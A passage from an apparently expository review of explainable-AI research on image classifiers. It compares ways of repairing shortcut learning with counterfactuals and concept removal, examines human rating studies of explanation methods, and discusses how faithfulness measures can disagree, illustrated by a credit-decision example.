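Delzer and Bender compared ways of repairing a classifier rather than ways of explaining it, though some repairs depend on explanations in different feature spaces. One method finds the direction of the unwanted concept in a hidden layer and projects it out. Another retrains the classifier with a penalty for responding to that direction. A third adds SCE's counterfactuals to the training data, as in the gain test. For comparison, they tried simpler remedies, such as retraining the final layer on a balanced subset of the data.

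The experiments used five sets of images. Four came in two versions with different planted imbalances, and the fifth had a natural flaw in that the size of an ovarian follicle predicted how mature it was. Each planted version had only 800 training images, with eight for each under-represented combination of class and cue. The table shows average accuracy across the four combinations for six of the nine cases.

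| Images | Before repair | Final layer retrained | Concept projected out | Response to concept penalised | Counterfactuals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue, shortcut in both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
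| Tissue, shortcut mainly in one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Adding counterfactuals gave the best average in six of the nine cases and the second-best in two. In the remaining case, the fifth row, the average did not improve, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The concept methods used labels showing which images contained the unwanted cue. Counterfactual repair didn't need those labels, but it relied on a second classifier, trained on balanced data, to judge every counterfactual.

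In the 2026 study, adding counterfactuals also worked better than projecting a concept out of a pretrained representation. For blond hair, the gain was 70.6% with counterfactuals and 22.6% with projection. Bender and colleagues explain that pretrained networks store a concept in several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves the others. For the same reason, explanations based on erasure can underestimate how much a classifier uses a concept if they remove only part of it.

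Delzer and Bender also tested whether heat maps could reveal the planted cues without labels. They grouped images with similar heat maps, hoping that each group would correspond to a different reason for the decision. This worked almost perfectly on the squares but produced no usable groups in four of the nine cases. For the squares, an intermediate layer separated the cue more clearly than the last layer before the output, while the other images usually needed a layer close to the output.

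Some of the heat maps counted as failures may have correctly shown what the classifier used. In the photographs of blond and non-blond people, the heat maps often grouped images by background colour instead of sex. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to predict the label in their small sample. A test that checks only for the planted flaw would count this as a mistake, even if the classifier did use the background.

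Sidney Bender co-wrote all three studies and helped to develop both SCE and DiDAE, so other groups still need to repeat the comparisons.

### What people's ratings measure

The simulated users in these studies know the right answer and follow a fixed rule, whereas real people may misread a picture or lose patience. Luss and colleagues asked 200 people, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, about CEM-MAF. This method explains an image's classification by the named attributes that would change its class and the regions that are enough to preserve it. The images came from 76 photographs of celebrities.

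Each participant completed 24 trials. In each trial, the participant saw a photograph and a sentence giving the classifier's prediction, such as that it showed a smiling young man. The participant then saw an explanation from CEM-MAF, LIME or Grad-CAM and rated its usefulness on a five-point scale, from not understanding it to completely understanding which features the system had used. Next, the participant saw a second explanation from a different method and rated how much it added. Another version of the survey showed CEM-MAF's attributes and image regions separately. Participants preferred the explanations that named what was missing.

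These ratings measure which explanations people like and feel they understand, but not which are faithful, because participants had no way to find out which features the classifier had used. When CEM-MAF explained a smile by "high cheekbones" although the mouth had visibly changed, someone could have found the explanation clear and useful while learning the wrong reason.

Asking people to predict what a classifier will do is a better test, because their answers can be checked against what it does. The evidence from such tests is limited. Adding a foil barely helped Yin and Neubig's participants predict a language model's output. Xie and colleagues' students improved far more, but they were only matching heat maps to labels. Bender and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which heat maps helped people judge a classifier's decisions no more than similar training examples did. Automatic scores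 for the heat maps barely predicted how much the maps helped.

The 2026 study used human judgement for some of its repairs. The researchers looked at pairs of images for each direction and decided whether that direction represented a legitimate reason, rather than checking every counterfactual. On the squares, this worked as well as the simulated user. For blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, partly because the directions were harder to tell apart. But these researchers had also built the method, and they acknowledge that their work lacks a blinded study in which people judge unselected counterfactuals from every method.

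### When measures of faithfulness disagree

When a classifier has no planted flaw, researchers have to choose a measure of faithfulness, and the choice can determine which explanation scores best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break such measures into three components. The comparisons are the changed inputs given to the classifier. The assessment rule specifies what should happen to the classifier's score on each input if the explanation is right. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number, usually by averaging.

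They give an example with four features that are all present, for which the classifier's score is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features:

| Importance of the four features | Average squared error | Score lost when only the top two features remain | Score lost when the top two features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
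| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity, in the second column, measures how poorly the explanation predicts the effect of removing each feature alone, so lower is better. Sufficiency, in the third, tests whether the top features can support the decision by themselves, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness, in the last, measures how much the decision depends on those features, so higher is better. A different explanation of the same decision scores best on each measure. This doesn't mean that any of the measures is wrong, because they test different claims.

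Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which claim to test. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice listing two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

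The choice of foil matters here too. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified instead of an ideal borrower.

Their analysis covers feature scores and selected sets of features, and they suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. The gain and the non-adversarial rate don't fit the scheme as it stands, because the gain involves retraining the classifier and the non-adversarial rate uses a second network. Altmeyer and colleagues' measure tests another claim by comparing a counterfactual with samples generated from the classifier.

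Choosing what to compare is harder when explanations use different feature spaces. Researchers usually test a pixel explanation by hiding pixels and a concept explanation by erasing directions from a hidden layer, so the two scores can't be ranked against each other. Turning both explanations into changed images would allow the same test for both, but the concept explanation's score would then depend partly on the network that generates the images. Even with the same images, the test has to match the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a watermark should change only the watermark, in many images, and record how much the classifier's score changes, even when the prediction stays the same. A rejected applicant needs to know whether a particular change to their own application would have led to approval.
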